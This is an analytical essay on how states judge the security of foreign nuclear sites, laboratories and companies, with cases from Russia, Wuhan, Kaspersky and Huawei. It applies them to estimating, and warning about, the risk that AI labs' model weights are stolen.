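The most detailed evidence came from Americans who had been inside the Russian sites. The US Department of Energy spent more than $1 billion over two decades on fences, locks, alarms and inventory systems there. Its teams wanted to see how the money was used, and GAO's auditors visited nine of the sites for the 2001 report.

The auditors thought the new equipment was reducing the risk of theft, but they also found problems at three sites. One had left the gate to its central storage facility open and unattended during the day. At another, the guards did nothing when the visitors set off the metal detectors, and the alarm cables were exposed, so a thief could easily have cut them. The third had received heavy containers that could be bolted to the floor, but some were empty while the site kept material in its old containers.

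The National Intelligence Council included the open gate in its 2002 edition and explained that employees found it too much trouble to keep working the combination lock. A satellite might have photographed the gate, but learning why it was open required asking someone.

Russia did not let Department of Energy teams into 104 of the 252 buildings that the department had identified as needing better security. The teams had access to all 36 buildings at naval fuel sites and 78 of the 89 at civilian sites, but only 34 of the 127 at nuclear weapons laboratories. The council counted differently in 2002 and reported weapons-usable material in over 300 buildings at over 40 facilities.

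As a compromise, from January 2000 the Americans let a site that refused entry offer photographs and videotapes taken before and after the work, a visit by a single American, or a written certificate from its director. No sensitive site had agreed to this by the time GAO reported. In 2007 GAO noted that Russia still denied access to two sites with vast amounts of material. In 2011 Russia was still keeping Americans out of the plants that temporarily stored some warheads before dismantling.

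ODNI attributed the refusals to Russian counterintelligence concerns, which were reasonable. As a result, the Americans knew most about the sites that held the least nuclear material. They may have judged the weapons laboratories too harshly or too leniently, since a secret site can have better guards than a university reactor but also worse security habits that no visitor has criticised.

In December 2014, after American sanctions over Ukraine, Russia ended nearly all of this cooperation. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) reports that, a few years later, officials and outside experts knew Russia's regulations had improved but disagreed about whether it was funding security properly. They did not know whether the sites followed the regulations. At one site, several kilometres of fencing, guard towers and sensors were unfinished when the Americans left, and nobody could check whether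 the Russians had completed them. Most of the latest direct assessments dated from 2014 or earlier.

GAO's public version leaves out classified material, and the CIA did not give the auditors the threat information they asked for, so the government may have known more. Even so, the comparison suggests that without access, the earlier reports could still have included the conclusion that undetected smuggling had occurred, because it rested mainly on seizures and Russian admissions. They would have contained little about whether the guards responded to alarms or the staff locked the gate.

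### The Wuhan Institute of Virology

The Wuhan Institute of Virology is a civilian research centre that studied bat coronaviruses for years before Covid-19 appeared in the same city in late 2019. American agencies have since tried to find out whether the first human infection came from an animal or through research. In 2023 Congress ordered them to declassify what they knew about the institute. ODNI (2023) published a short report in June and put the material that might have exposed its sources in a classified annex.

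#### Its safety practices

On safety, the agencies concluded only that some of the institute's researchers "probably did not use adequate biosafety precautions at least some of the time" when handling coronaviruses related to SARS. As of January 2019 the institute's staff were doing experiments on these viruses at biosafety level 2, on a scale where level 4 is the strictest, although researchers had acknowledged since 2017 that such viruses could infect humans directly. The institute also had too few trained people for its level-4 laboratory about a year after the laboratory was accredited. American diplomats had reported a very similar shortage in a January 2018 cable after visiting the institute, so here too a visit seems to have produced some of the better evidence.

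ODNI was cautious about evidence that looked more damning than it was. A 2020 inspection found ageing equipment and a need for better ventilation and disinfection, but ODNI warned that these findings did not necessarily describe conditions before the outbreak, because the inspection took place during the institute's emergency response to the pandemic. The agencies also thought that a biosafety course the institute held in November 2019 looked routine rather than like a reaction to an accident, because the institute had been working on safety improvements since at least the middle of that year.

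The agencies knew of no accident that could have started the pandemic, and had no indication that the institute held the virus or a close ancestor beforehand. The closest relative they knew it held was 96.2% similar, and they thought a direct ancestor would have to be more than 99% similar. Several researchers had fallen ill in autumn 2019, but several diseases could have caused their symptoms, and the agencies decided that the illnesses favoured neither explanation.

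Chinese authorities probably had better evidence. China's National Security Commission investigated the institute in early 2020 and took blood samples from its researchers. Institute officials later told the World Health Organization that all staff samples had tested negative for antibodies to the virus. The American agencies thought the institute still had blood samples and health records for its laboratory staff that might hold an answer, but they couldn't get them. Some other evidence may be gone. U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group that has sued for government records on the subject, describes in *Report shows U.S. intelligence on the Wuhan Institute of Virology is thin* an early Chinese order to laboratories to incinerate viral samples or hand them over to approved laboratories.

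#### Why the agencies disagreed

In 2023 the National Intelligence Council and four agencies thought that the COVID-19 virus most likely came from an infected animal. The Department of Energy and the FBI thought a laboratory incident more likely, though for different reasons. The CIA and one other agency could not decide. All of them considered both explanations plausible and agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon.

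ODNI said the agencies disagreed because they gave different weight to intelligence reports and scientific papers, and treated the gaps in both differently. The agencies have not published their reasoning in detail, but a simple calculation with invented numbers shows how a gap in the evidence could by itself lead them to different conclusions.

Suppose two agencies both start at a 60% chance that the pandemic began with research at the institute, and neither has found any sign that the institute held the virus. The first thinks that if the institute had held it, American intelligence would have found out 70% of the time. Finding nothing is therefore fairly strong evidence, and the agency's estimate falls to about 31%. The second thinks American intelligence would have found out only 20% of the time, so its estimate falls only to about 55%. The agencies have read the same files but now disagree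 about which origin is more likely.

This kind of disagreement is hard to settle because it is about how much American spies can see inside a Chinese institute. Better science on the virus might resolve it indirectly, and so might a defector, but more discussion of the existing reports probably wouldn't.

#### What low confidence meant

In January 2025 the CIA joined the agencies that favoured a laboratory origin. In *The Lab-Leak Memos*, Hart quotes the council's internal memo on the change, released in 2026 through a lawsuit by U.S. Right to Know. Hart's newsletter favours the laboratory explanation, but he reports the details that weaken his case. The CIA had "low confidence in this judgment", as did the Department of Energy, while the FBI had moderate confidence. Four agencies and the council still preferred an animal origin.

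The CIA judged that research was the more likely cause, but on grounds so weak that one good report could reverse the judgement. Much of the public discussion overlooked this weakness and assumed that an important new fact had prompted the CIA's change. The memo does mention new reporting, but to explain why two unnamed agencies changed their confidence levels.

The number of agencies on each side is also a poor guide, because they share much of their evidence. The Department of Energy said in a 2023 memo that it had no authority to collect intelligence on the question and relied on other agencies.

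Germany's foreign intelligence service reached a much stronger judgement. German newspapers reported in March 2025 that in 2020 it had put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80 to 95%. The service has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether it had better sources or was more willing to trust the ones it had.

The 2023 memo also listed the gaps in what the agencies knew and their plans for filling them. For the first two gaps, the entry was "No specific action planned". Three and a half years into the question, much of the relevant staff also had other work. People reading a low-confidence estimate tend to assume that the agencies are working to improve it, so these details affect how such estimates should be read.

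In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, released more files and accused Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist, of lying to Congress about the subject. Fauci has repeatedly denied misleading lawmakers. Çebi Demir reported in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (2026) that the agencies still had no definitive conclusion.

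### What carries over to an AI lab

When police seize smuggled uranium, they can weigh it, scientists can often estimate from its composition where it came from, and the smuggler no longer has it. A seized hard drive of stolen model weights might be one copy of many. Police will also seldom seize one, since a thief can send the file abroad over a network without passing a border guard. An analyst is therefore unlikely to collect a series of cases like the Georgian ones, and without them she has much weaker grounds for saying that undetected thefts have occurred.

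A Russian site with good inventory records could have discovered a theft by weighing its uranium. A lab can't detect stolen files this way, because copying removes nothing. The nearest equivalent is a log of who opened the files and how much data left the network, and it helps only if the lab was keeping it before the theft. A foreign intelligence service might at least learn whether a lab keeps such logs, which would be similar to knowing that 20% of Russian sites reported their inventories.

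Judgements about everyday practice transfer better to AI labs. An analyst could copy the form of the Wuhan finding and write that some of a lab's researchers probably kept unreleased weights on their laptops at least some of the time during 2026. A former employee could confirm or contradict that. Agencies could also agree on it while disagreeing about whether anyone had stolen the weights, just as the American agencies published a common judgement on Wuhan's safety practices but split on the origin of the virus. The estimate needs to keep the two judgements separate, because readers who learn that a lab was careless will be tempted to conclude that its weights were stolen.

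The largest difference between Russia's nuclear sites and AI labs is access. Russia let Americans into its nuclear sites because it badly needed the money, and it still kept them out of most buildings at the weapons laboratories. Leading AI companies don't need a rival government's money, and their secrets are more like a weapons laboratory's than a university reactor's. An assessing state would probably start roughly where the Americans ended up after 2014, with published rules, some guesses about budgets and a few old observations. Those observations would also go out of date faster, because a lab can change who has access to its model weights in an afternoon, while a fence standing in 2014 was probably still there in 2020.

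## When the assessing state has broken into the lab

An assessing state that can't send visitors to a foreign lab may be able to hack it or recruit someone on its staff. If it gets in, it will have better evidence than a published policy or a disgruntled former employee could provide. In December 2026, after the Financial Times reported poor security grades for OpenAI and Anthropic, Anthropic answered that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). That objection would not apply to a foreign intelligence service that had been inside Anthropic's network, though the service could hardly disclose its access publicly.

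A state that has broken into a rival's AI lab has the best proof that the lab's files can be stolen, but it may have stolen some itself, or could by copying one. Anyone who uses this evidence has to ask separately how much the break-in proves about the lab's security, what it leaves hidden, what the intruding state now wants, and whether others should believe what that state says about the lab.

### How much one break-in proves

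The numbers here are invented. Suppose an analyst thinks a lab is equally likely to be weak or strong, and knows that her country's hackers get into 80% of weak labs and 20% of strong ones. If they tried 100 labs of each kind, they would break into 80 weak labs and 20 strong ones, so 80% of the labs they broke into would be weak. If they get into this lab, she should put the chance that it is weak at 80%.

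A break-in is strong evidence that a lab is weak only if the service gets into weak labs much more often than strong ones. A top state service might get into 98% of weak labs and 90% of strong ones, so a successful break-in would raise an analyst's estimate that the lab is weak only from 50% to 52%. American and Chinese services may well have success rates like these, since Anthropic says that no leading developer is secure against the most capable states.

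For a service that good, a failure would be much more informative and would cut the chance that the lab is weak to about 17%. But hackers can fail for reasons unrelated to the lab, such as having other priorities or stopping early for fear of discovery. With the 80% and 20% rates, a failure after a serious attempt lowers the chance that the lab is weak from 50% to 20%. If half of all attempts are so feeble that they would fail against any lab, and the analyst doesn't know which kind this was, a failure lowers it only to 40%.

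The break-in is weaker evidence about whether a ransomware gang could get in. Suppose a gang could get into 30% of weak labs and 2% of strong ones. The analyst would have put the gang's chance of success at 16% before the state's break-in and, using the first pair of rates, would raise it only to about 24% afterwards.

How the hackers got in is more informative than the fact that they succeeded. If they found a password in an open database, almost anybody could have done the same. If they needed a previously unknown software flaw and an engineer they had spent a year recruiting, the lab might still be secure against criminals. An analyst should ask the operators for the easiest route that worked, the tools they used, the time it took and how far they got. A break-in that reached the staff's messages but not the weights leaves open the main question of whether the weights could be stolen.

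Even a good record of the method goes out of date as tools improve. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, a freely available hacking framework that uses AI to automate much of an intrusion. According to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, intruders using it sometimes reached privileged accounts in under three hours. A much less skilled criminal may now be able to use a route that only skilled state operators could have followed in 2025.

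### What the intruder may miss

Hackers inside a network see only the parts they have reached. They may know one way in very well and nothing about an employee who is carrying files out on a drive. They also can't be sure that the lab hasn't noticed them. If it has, it may leave them alone while it studies them, or show them what it wants them to see.

The attack on Sony Pictures shows how much a state can miss even with deep access to a rival's networks. In November 2014 hackers wiped the company's computers and began publishing its emails. The FBI blamed North Korea within weeks. In January 2015 The New York Times reported, citing officials and a leaked document, that the US National Security Agency had been getting into North Korean networks since 2010. Software hidden there had reportedly provided the evidence that persuaded President Obama that North Korea was responsible.

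This access did not prevent the attack on Sony. American officials told the newspaper that they had seen the phishing emails that began the operation in September, but that the emails had not looked unusual. Investigators worked out only afterwards that the North Koreans had stolen a Sony administrator's login and spent about two months exploring the company's systems. The evidence was good enough to identify the attacker once the attack was known. An assessing state that breaks into a lab, or into the networks of people who might rob it, should expect the same difficulty in recognising a theft while it is happening.

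### Israel's view from inside Kaspersky

The closest known parallel to an assessing state finding other thieves inside a foreign company involves Kaspersky, a Moscow firm that makes antivirus software. The software has to read every file on a computer, and it can send suspicious ones back to the company. In 2017 about 400 million people used it, including officials at some two dozen American agencies.

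The New York Times reported in October 2017 that Israeli hackers had got into Kaspersky's network in 2014 (the article also ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets*). From there they reportedly watched Russian government hackers use the company's software to search computers around the world for the code names of American intelligence programmes. Israel gave the NSA screenshots and other documents.

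The officials who described this were anonymous. *More on Kaspersky and the Stolen NSA Attack Tools*, on Schneier on Security, noted that the Washington Post also reported it. The two newspapers may have relied on some of the same people. *Israel Exposed Russian Hack into U.S. Intelligence, the New York Times Reports* (Kahan, 2017) says that Eugene Kaspersky, the company's founder, had said in July that the people who hacked his firm had "offices North of Tel-Aviv". His remark supports the claim that Israel broke in, but not the claim about what it saw.

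The Israelis don't seem to have gone in to assess Kaspersky's security. The company discovered them in mid-2015, when an engineer was testing a new detection tool, and concluded that they were mainly interested in its research on government hackers, including American and British ones. What they saw of the Russians was probably a by-product. The intruders had also gone unnoticed for months at a security company, which is stronger evidence against its detection than any assurance it could have given in its favour.

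Kaspersky's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* gives an innocent explanation of part of the story. In September 2014 the company's software detected hacking tools on a computer in the Baltimore area that belonged to the Equation Group, Kaspersky's name for hackers whom others identify as the NSA. The software automatically sent the company an archive that turned out to contain the tools' source code and four Word documents with classification markings. An analyst told Eugene Kaspersky, who had the archive deleted. The company found no sign that the files had left its network.

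The owner of the same computer had switched off the antivirus program to install a pirated copy of Microsoft Office, which contained a back door, a hidden way in for an outsider. Within two months the antivirus program raised alarms about 121 other malicious or suspicious items. Kaspersky (2017) concluded that several outsiders might have taken files from the machine without going through the company.

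Kaspersky also suggested how an Israeli officer could have misread an analyst's screen. In 2015 one of its analysts wrote a search rule containing the word "secret" and its Georgian equivalent, to find spyware that looked for files with those words in their names. Somebody watching him type might have thought he was looking for secrets himself.

Kaspersky had an interest in clearing itself, and its explanation covers only some of what the Israelis reportedly saw. A search rule for malware would not account for files arriving on Russian intelligence computers. Kaspersky's failure to find other intruders is weak evidence that there were none, given how long it had taken to find the Israelis. But no government has published the screenshots, so outsiders can't tell how much interpretation they needed. Even if the Israeli account is right, seeing data leave the company doesn't show whether Kaspersky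 helped the Russians, unknowingly employed some of their agents, or had no idea that they were using its software.

#### The American ban

In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's products. The New York Times reported that the order rested largely on what Israel had found. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018) gives different official reasons: the software's deep access to computers, the flow of customers' data to servers in Russia or accessible from it, the company's ties to Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that let the security services demand help.

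Elaine Duke, the acting secretary, wrote that the unclassified information supported her decision and that classified information supported it further. She made no finding that Kaspersky had done anything wrong, because in her view the risk existed whether or not anyone had exploited it. Both accounts of the ban could be true, since secret evidence may have persuaded officials to act while public evidence gave them a reason they could defend. Kaspersky complained that the case relied on uncorroborated, anonymous sources. Congress turned the ban into law, the court dismissed the company's lawsuits, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (November 2018).

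An assessing state that has been inside a lab can argue from the lab's visible weaknesses without mentioning the break-in, but only if the visible evidence is strong enough by itself. The Kaspersky screenshots would have been alarming whatever the company sold and wherever it was based, but they were much easier to replace with visible evidence because it was a Russian company selling antivirus software.

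### Keeping the access or warning the lab

Israel could warn Washington without telling Kaspersky how it had broken in, but a state inside a rival's lab can prevent a theft only by telling the lab, directly or otherwise. A lab that then fixes the vulnerability shuts out the state as well, so the state's interest in reducing theft by others conflicts with its interest in continuing to spy.

The United States handles a similar conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. When an American agency finds a software flaw that nobody else has reported, it can tell the maker, who will repair it, or keep it secret for spying. According to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*, the agency submits the flaw and recommends disclosing or keeping it. Other agencies with an interest agree or object, and an interagency board decides. The board weighs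 defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commercial interests and relations with other countries.

In fiscal year 2023 the US government disclosed 39 flaws through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* lists 29 as new submissions and 10 as reconsidered cases from earlier years. It doesn't give the number that were repaired, and the published figures don't show how many flaws the government kept secret. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* notes that loopholes let agencies exclude some flaws from review.

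For an AI lab, the procedure works best when the flaw is in a product that the assessing state's own companies also use. The state can report the flaw to the maker, and the lab will get the fix along with every other customer, without learning who had been exploiting the flaw. The procedure doesn't help when the flaw is specific to the lab, such as a careless contractor's password, because only the lab can fix it and warning the lab would reveal that somebody had been looking.

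#### Working out the choice

Suppose that a third party has a 20% chance of stealing the lab's weights this year, and that a warning would cut this to 5%. The assessing state should warn if

0.15 × harm from a theft > value of the access + cost of exposure

The harm is what a theft would cost the assessing state. The cost of exposure covers diplomatic trouble and the loss of hacking methods that the rival could now recognise. A warning costs the state $1.3 billion if the year's access is worth $1 billion and exposure would cost $300 million. If a theft would cost $10 billion, a warning saves an expected $1.5 billion, so the state should warn, though only just. If a theft would cost $8 billion, the expected saving falls to $1.2 billion and the state should keep quiet.

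A lab may also ignore the warning. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", as The Indian Express reported. If the lab in the $10 billion example has only a 50% chance of acting, the expected saving falls to $750 million. The expected loss of access also halves, to $500 million, because the state keeps its access if the lab does nothing. But the $300 million cost of exposure stays the same, so the warning costs $800 million in total and is no longer worth sending.

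Officials can easily bias the calculation. The agency that runs the intrusion knows exactly what it gains and will argue for that in detail, while the theft that giving up the access might prevent is hypothetical and would mostly hurt people outside the agency. The access is also less useful for detecting other thieves than it may seem, because a thief may have finished copying by the time the agency's hackers notice.

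The formula also leaves out harm to the rival. Suppose a theft would cost each country $6 billion. A warning would save the assessing state $900 million, but it would give up $1.3 billion by sending one, so it would stay silent. The warning would have saved the two countries $1.8 billion in total. Both would therefore do better if each could rely on the other to send warnings, which is the main reason to look for a rule.

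Governments sometimes warn rivals about other dangers. In December 2017 Vladimir Putin thanked Donald Trump for a CIA tip that had helped Russia stop an attack in St Petersburg. In March 2024 American officials warned that extremists might attack concerts in Moscow. Putin said such public warnings resembled blackmail, and a few days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near the city. A warning to an AI lab would meet the same suspicion, with more reason, because the state sending it would have broken in.

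### When thieves rob the intruder

An intelligence service that steals dangerous things has to protect them. In August 2016, as Kaspersky recounts, an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers claimed online to have the Equation Group's files. Over the following months it published NSA hacking tools. One, called EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows that the agency had used for more than five years, according to The Washington Post. Microsoft had issued a patch in March 2017, a month before the group released the tool, but many users hadn't installed it. In May a worm called WannaCry used the flaw to lock computers around the world, including those of British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

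The NSA had presumably judged for years that this flaw's value outweighed the danger of keeping it. That judgment would have been wrong if it left out the chance of losing the tool. Demands for more openness after the leak helped persuade the White House to publish a fuller version of the disclosure process in November 2017, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). The NSA worker with the pirated copy of Office had separately lost some of the agency's secrets in a simpler way, by taking them home.

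Copying the model weights would create a similar danger, because a thief could then steal them from either the lab or the assessing state. If the lab has a 20% chance of being robbed this year and the state's own storage has a 3% chance, the chance that at least one of them loses the model is about 22%, a small increase. If the lab's risk is only 5%, the combined risk is nearly 8%, an increase of more than half. A state that copies weights from a well-protected lab may therefore do more to spread the model than all the other thieves it was worried about.

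The intrusion can also weaken the lab. Investigators found that the Israelis had left several back doors in Kaspersky's systems. A back door may admit anyone who discovers it, so an assessing state that leaves one in a lab reduces the security it is trying to measure. In their estimate, the state's analysts ought to count its own back doors among the lab's weaknesses and disclose whether it has copied the lab's weights. If stolen weights later appear on the internet, officials who don't know about that copy will blame the lab.

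### Whether others should believe the intruder

In March 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had broken into the headquarters of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. Through the operation, called Shotgiant, the NSA wanted to find out whether Huawei had links to the Chinese army. It also wanted to learn how to exploit Huawei's equipment so that it could spy on the company's customers in other countries.

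The first purpose was an assessment much like one a state might make of an AI lab. In 2012 a committee of the House of Representatives had publicly warned American companies against buying from Huawei, but its unclassified report contained no proof that the company had spied for China. The leaked documents that the newspapers described did not clearly show whether Huawei had ties to the army either.

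A Huawei executive, William Plummer, replied that if the story was true, the Americans must know that the company was independent and should say so. He had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and failing to find a link doesn't prove that none exists. But he had noticed a real problem with this kind of evidence, which is that the intruder chooses which findings to release. The United States would have had good reason to publicise a link to the army and little reason to announce that it had searched Huawei's servers and found little.

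The same selection would distort a state's claims about a rival lab. Suppose an ally of the assessing state initially sees a 50% chance that the lab is weak. If the state's hackers would call 90% of weak labs weak, and also 60% of strong ones because the accusation suits their government, the accusation should raise the ally's estimate only to 60%. This could happen without any lying, because a service can report every flaw it finds in a strong lab and omit the defences that stopped it.

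An intruding state may also have a reason to describe the lab's security too favorably. If it wants that security to stay as it is, it will avoid public criticism that could prompt improvements. Its silence about a lab is therefore no reassurance, and its praise deserves even less weight. A claim deserves more weight when the state gives up something by making it, such as a warning that leads the lab to fix a vulnerability the state is still using. A state gives up very little by admitting to a break-in after the lab has already ended its access.

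Others can also check part of the claim. An ally can ask the state whether it still has access, whether it has taken anything, and who else knew of the way in, then compare the answers with evidence that the state didn't supply. The state may refuse to answer, particularly about whether it has copied the weights. If it does, the ally should assume that the state might have copied them.

### How the intrusion looks from inside the lab

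Ben Buchanan, an American scholar who later advised President Biden's White House on AI, explained in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) why even a well-meant intrusion can frighten its target. He extended an older idea in international relations, the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. If one country builds up its army purely for defence, its neighbour can't be sure that the army won't attack, and may build up its own army in response.

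In Buchanan's version, states have good defensive reasons to break into each other's networks, because they can learn what a rival's hackers are planning and prepare for it. But a serious cyberattack also needs access, often months in advance, because the attackers have to learn how the target's systems work. A defender who discovers an intruder sees much the same thing whether the intruder is gathering intelligence for defense or preparing an attack. If he assumes the worst, he may respond with intrusions of his own, which will look equally threatening to the other side.

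Some scholars think this fear is exaggerated. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argued in 2019 that cyber operations are poor tools for escalating a conflict, since they take a long time to prepare, often fail and usually do limited damage. Joshua Rovner, a specialist in intelligence, treats most hacking between states as a contest between spies, which rivals have long been able to tolerate. An intrusion also can't frighten a rival that never discovers it.

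Recent events mostly support these critics. In December 2026, after American officials linked suspected intrusions at several government agencies to Chinese hackers, Trump told Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us". Beijing denied the accusations, and neither government treated them as the start of a war. Kaspersky responded to intruders in its own systems by publishing a technical report.

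The critics' case is weaker for an AI lab, because the damage may not be limited. A lab that finds an intruder near its weights has to assume he has copied them, and copying can't be undone the way a damaged power station can be repaired. If he could also change files on the training computers, he may have tampered with the model, and the lab might have to retrain it or use it without fully trusting it. Neither fear would go away if the intruder's government explained that it had only wanted to assess the lab's security. The explanation would be hard to believe, and even a sincere government might later change its mind and use the access it already had.

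Discovery of the break-in would also make an agreement harder to reach, because a government that had just found foreign hackers in its leading AI company would be under pressure to refuse talks about inspections or shared warnings. The assessing state would have a better estimate of one lab's security but might go years without an easier way of getting such estimates.

### Rules that two rivals could adopt

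States that break into a rival's AI labs currently admit nothing. Neither government has to trust the other or reveal its methods, there are no promises to verify, and an intrusion that nobody mentions causes no diplomatic crisis. But each intelligence service may know about dangerous security holes in the other country's labs and leave them open to criminals. If Washington and Beijing are both doing this, each is running a risk that the other could remove with a short warning.

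#### Warning through a go-between

A state could pass warnings through a third party, such as a neutral government, a software maker or an established organisation that handles security incidents. The third party would pass on a description of the weakness without naming the sender. If only two or three countries could have found the weakness, the lab's government will still guess who sent the warning, but both governments would have a way to avoid a public accusation.

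A lab can check a warning about its security, which is unusual among claims of this kind. It can look at the server named in the message and see whether it is open, without trusting the sender's motives or seeing the sender's evidence. It should still design its own repair and not install anything that comes with the message, since a hostile service could use a true warning to trick it into creating a worse vulnerability.

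The lab can't check whether the state has reported everything it knows. An intelligence service could report three unimportant security holes and keep the one it uses. The rule would still be worth having, because closing some holes is better than closing none, but neither government should treat the warnings it receives as a complete list. Regular exchanges would help a little, because a state would lose credibility if it sent no warnings for two years while criminals robbed labs that its hackers were known to be watching.

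#### Separating the assessors from the exploiters

A state could assign people who don't run the intrusions or benefit from them to grade the security of foreign labs. They would see the evidence, but another part of the government would decide whether to keep the access. This should reduce the temptation to call a lab secure in order to keep access to it, or insecure in order to justify breaking in.

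United Nations inspections in Iraq showed what can happen without such a division. The UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, had worked since 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Its staff came largely from member governments. The Iraqi security units that hid evidence from the inspectors also guarded Saddam Hussein. UNSCOM therefore had a legitimate reason to eavesdrop on them, and an intelligence agency that wanted to overthrow Saddam had its own reason to do the same.

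In January 1999 American officials told The New York Times that American spies had worked undercover on UNSCOM's inspection teams. That March The Washington Post reported that the United States had also hidden listening equipment in the inspectors' remote-camera system and used it to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. Iraq had made such accusations for years, often as an excuse for obstruction, and the reports showed that it had been at least partly right.

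The inspectors had left just before American and British bombing in December 1998, and none returned for nearly four years. Iraq had repeatedly obstructed them and wanted the economic sanctions lifted, so the spying wasn't the only reason, but it made the old commission much easier to reject. The UN replaced it with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. Hans Blix, who led the new body, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted on giving them none in return.

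Blix's rule worked for an international organisation whose member governments could watch what it did. A national government could adopt the same division privately, and probably should, because it would improve its own estimates. But a rival would have almost no way to check that the division was real. In 2013 a review group appointed by Obama recommended making the NSA's defensive branch a separate agency, but in 2016 the NSA instead merged it more closely with its spying branch. Even if the two had been separated, Beijing would have had only Washington's word that they no longer shared information.

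#### Promising not to copy weights

A pledge could accept that states will break into labs and forbid only the most dangerous step, copying the weights. To show that they can reach the weights, hackers need at most to list the files or read a tiny part of one. Wiz did something like this when it listed the tables in DeepSeek's exposed database and stopped. An assessing state that kept to this limit would learn nearly everything it needed about the lab's defences without creating another copy for somebody to steal.

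The United States and China have tried a pledge of this general kind. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' commercial benefit. The following year the security firm FireEye reported seeing far fewer Chinese intrusions, but the decline had started before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken its promise, which China denied. The pledge also did not cover spying for national security. Model weights are useful to both companies and armies, so a government that had copied some could claim the pledge allowed it.

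A new pledge could close that gap by covering the theft of model weights for any purpose. The lab itself would be best placed to check it. Weight files are so large that a lab that records how much data leaves its network might be able to show that an intruder had sent out far too little data to include them. But a lab with such good records is less likely to have an intruder, and a badly defended lab, which most needs the pledge, would often have no logs to show whether the other state had kept it. A hacker who copied the weights between machines inside the lab to test its alarms would also leave records that look very much like preparation for theft.

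## Sharing the judgement without exposing the source

An assessing state often needs others to believe its estimate of a foreign lab's security. It may want an ally to stop sharing data with the lab, or the lab's own government to order repairs. Either will ask how the state knows, and a full answer could end the spying that produced the estimate. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this a disclosure dilemma. A state gains by exposing what a rival is doing, but the rival then changes its behaviour and the state can no longer observe it.

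Carnegie and Carson's examples come from war and nuclear crises. After Germany released drone photographs from the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders went back to the killing fields to destroy the mass graves. In an early draft of their book, Carnegie and Carson also quote CIA memos written after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy had published photographs of the Soviet missiles, and the agency complained that Moscow now knew which mistakes to avoid. The CIA had a professional interest in calling the damage serious. The photographs had also helped Kennedy win support, so publishing a secret can be worth the damage it does.

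Sharing a judgement about an AI lab's security carries an extra risk, because thieves could also use a precise account of the lab's weakness. The assessing state therefore has to protect the lab as well as its own source, even if it cares only about the source.

### How a few facts identify a source

Suppose a lab employs 4,000 people, and one of them tells a foreign service three things: the lab keeps a spare copy of its unreleased weights on a test server, somebody switched off the server's alarm, and a manager objected. The service publishes all three. A different random tenth of the staff knows each fact.

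The lab's security team can list the 400 or so people who knew about the spare copy. About 40 of them also knew about the alarm, and about four of those knew about the manager. That puts the informant on a list with roughly four innocent colleagues, and the team could investigate all of them in a week. A fourth fact of the same kind would probably leave only the informant on the list.

In practice, knowledge isn't spread at random. If the same 400 people knew all three facts, releasing the second and third wouldn't narrow the list of suspects. If only six people knew about the manager, that fact alone would be enough to endanger the informant. The informant may not know how many colleagues share a secret, so the service can easily misjudge the risk of exposure. It also has to consider everything already released, because a fact that is harmless by itself can identify the informant when combined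 with one that an ally leaked two years ago.

Vaguer wording makes the source much harder to identify. If the service writes "a machine outside the main system" instead of "a test server", and describes the other two facts just as vaguely, perhaps half the staff would know each one. About 500 people would then know all three.

Quoting a document is riskier than describing it because the exact wording can identify the source. A lab that varies a memo's wording in twelve places, with two options for each, can produce 4,096 versions, enough to give each of 4,000 employees a different one. A published quotation containing six of those places would narrow the possible sources to about 60.

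The same reasoning applies to a break-in. If a published detail was stored on only three machines, the lab knows where to look for the intruder.

### From a bare conclusion to full publication

The service could write up this finding in several ways. Three of them might look like this:

- **Bare conclusion:** "It is likely that an employee acting alone could copy this lab's unreleased weights."
- **Sanitised version:** "It is likely that, in the first half of 2026, an employee acting alone could have copied this lab's unreleased weights. At least one copy was outside the main system, and the lab was not monitoring it fully. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, which depends mainly on one source with direct access."
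- **Full finding:** "On 3 March an engineer on the storage team told our officer that a spare copy of the weights is on a test server. His team switched off the server's alarm in February because it kept going off at night. His manager objected by email."

Sharing only the conclusion protects the engineer almost completely, though it tells the lab that somebody is studying it. It will convince only readers who already trust the service. Carnegie and Carson point out that a state making such a claim nearly always has a stake in the outcome, so a sensible reader will suspect manipulation.

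American agencies have a standard procedure for producing a sanitised version. An analyst writes a secret report and adds a passage, called a tearline, that gives the substance without the details that would identify the source. Officials used to tear the page at the line and pass on the lower part. An ally's analysts can check whether the passage fits their own evidence, and they learn from it that the judgement depends on one person.

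Listeners who are told about a source still have to trust the description, which may leave out the most important doubt. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the UN Security Council about mobile biological weapons laboratories in Iraq. He described the source as an eyewitness, an Iraqi chemical engineer, but the man had made the story up. The listeners could not know that German intelligence was handling him, that American officers had hardly met him, or that some officials thought he was unreliable.

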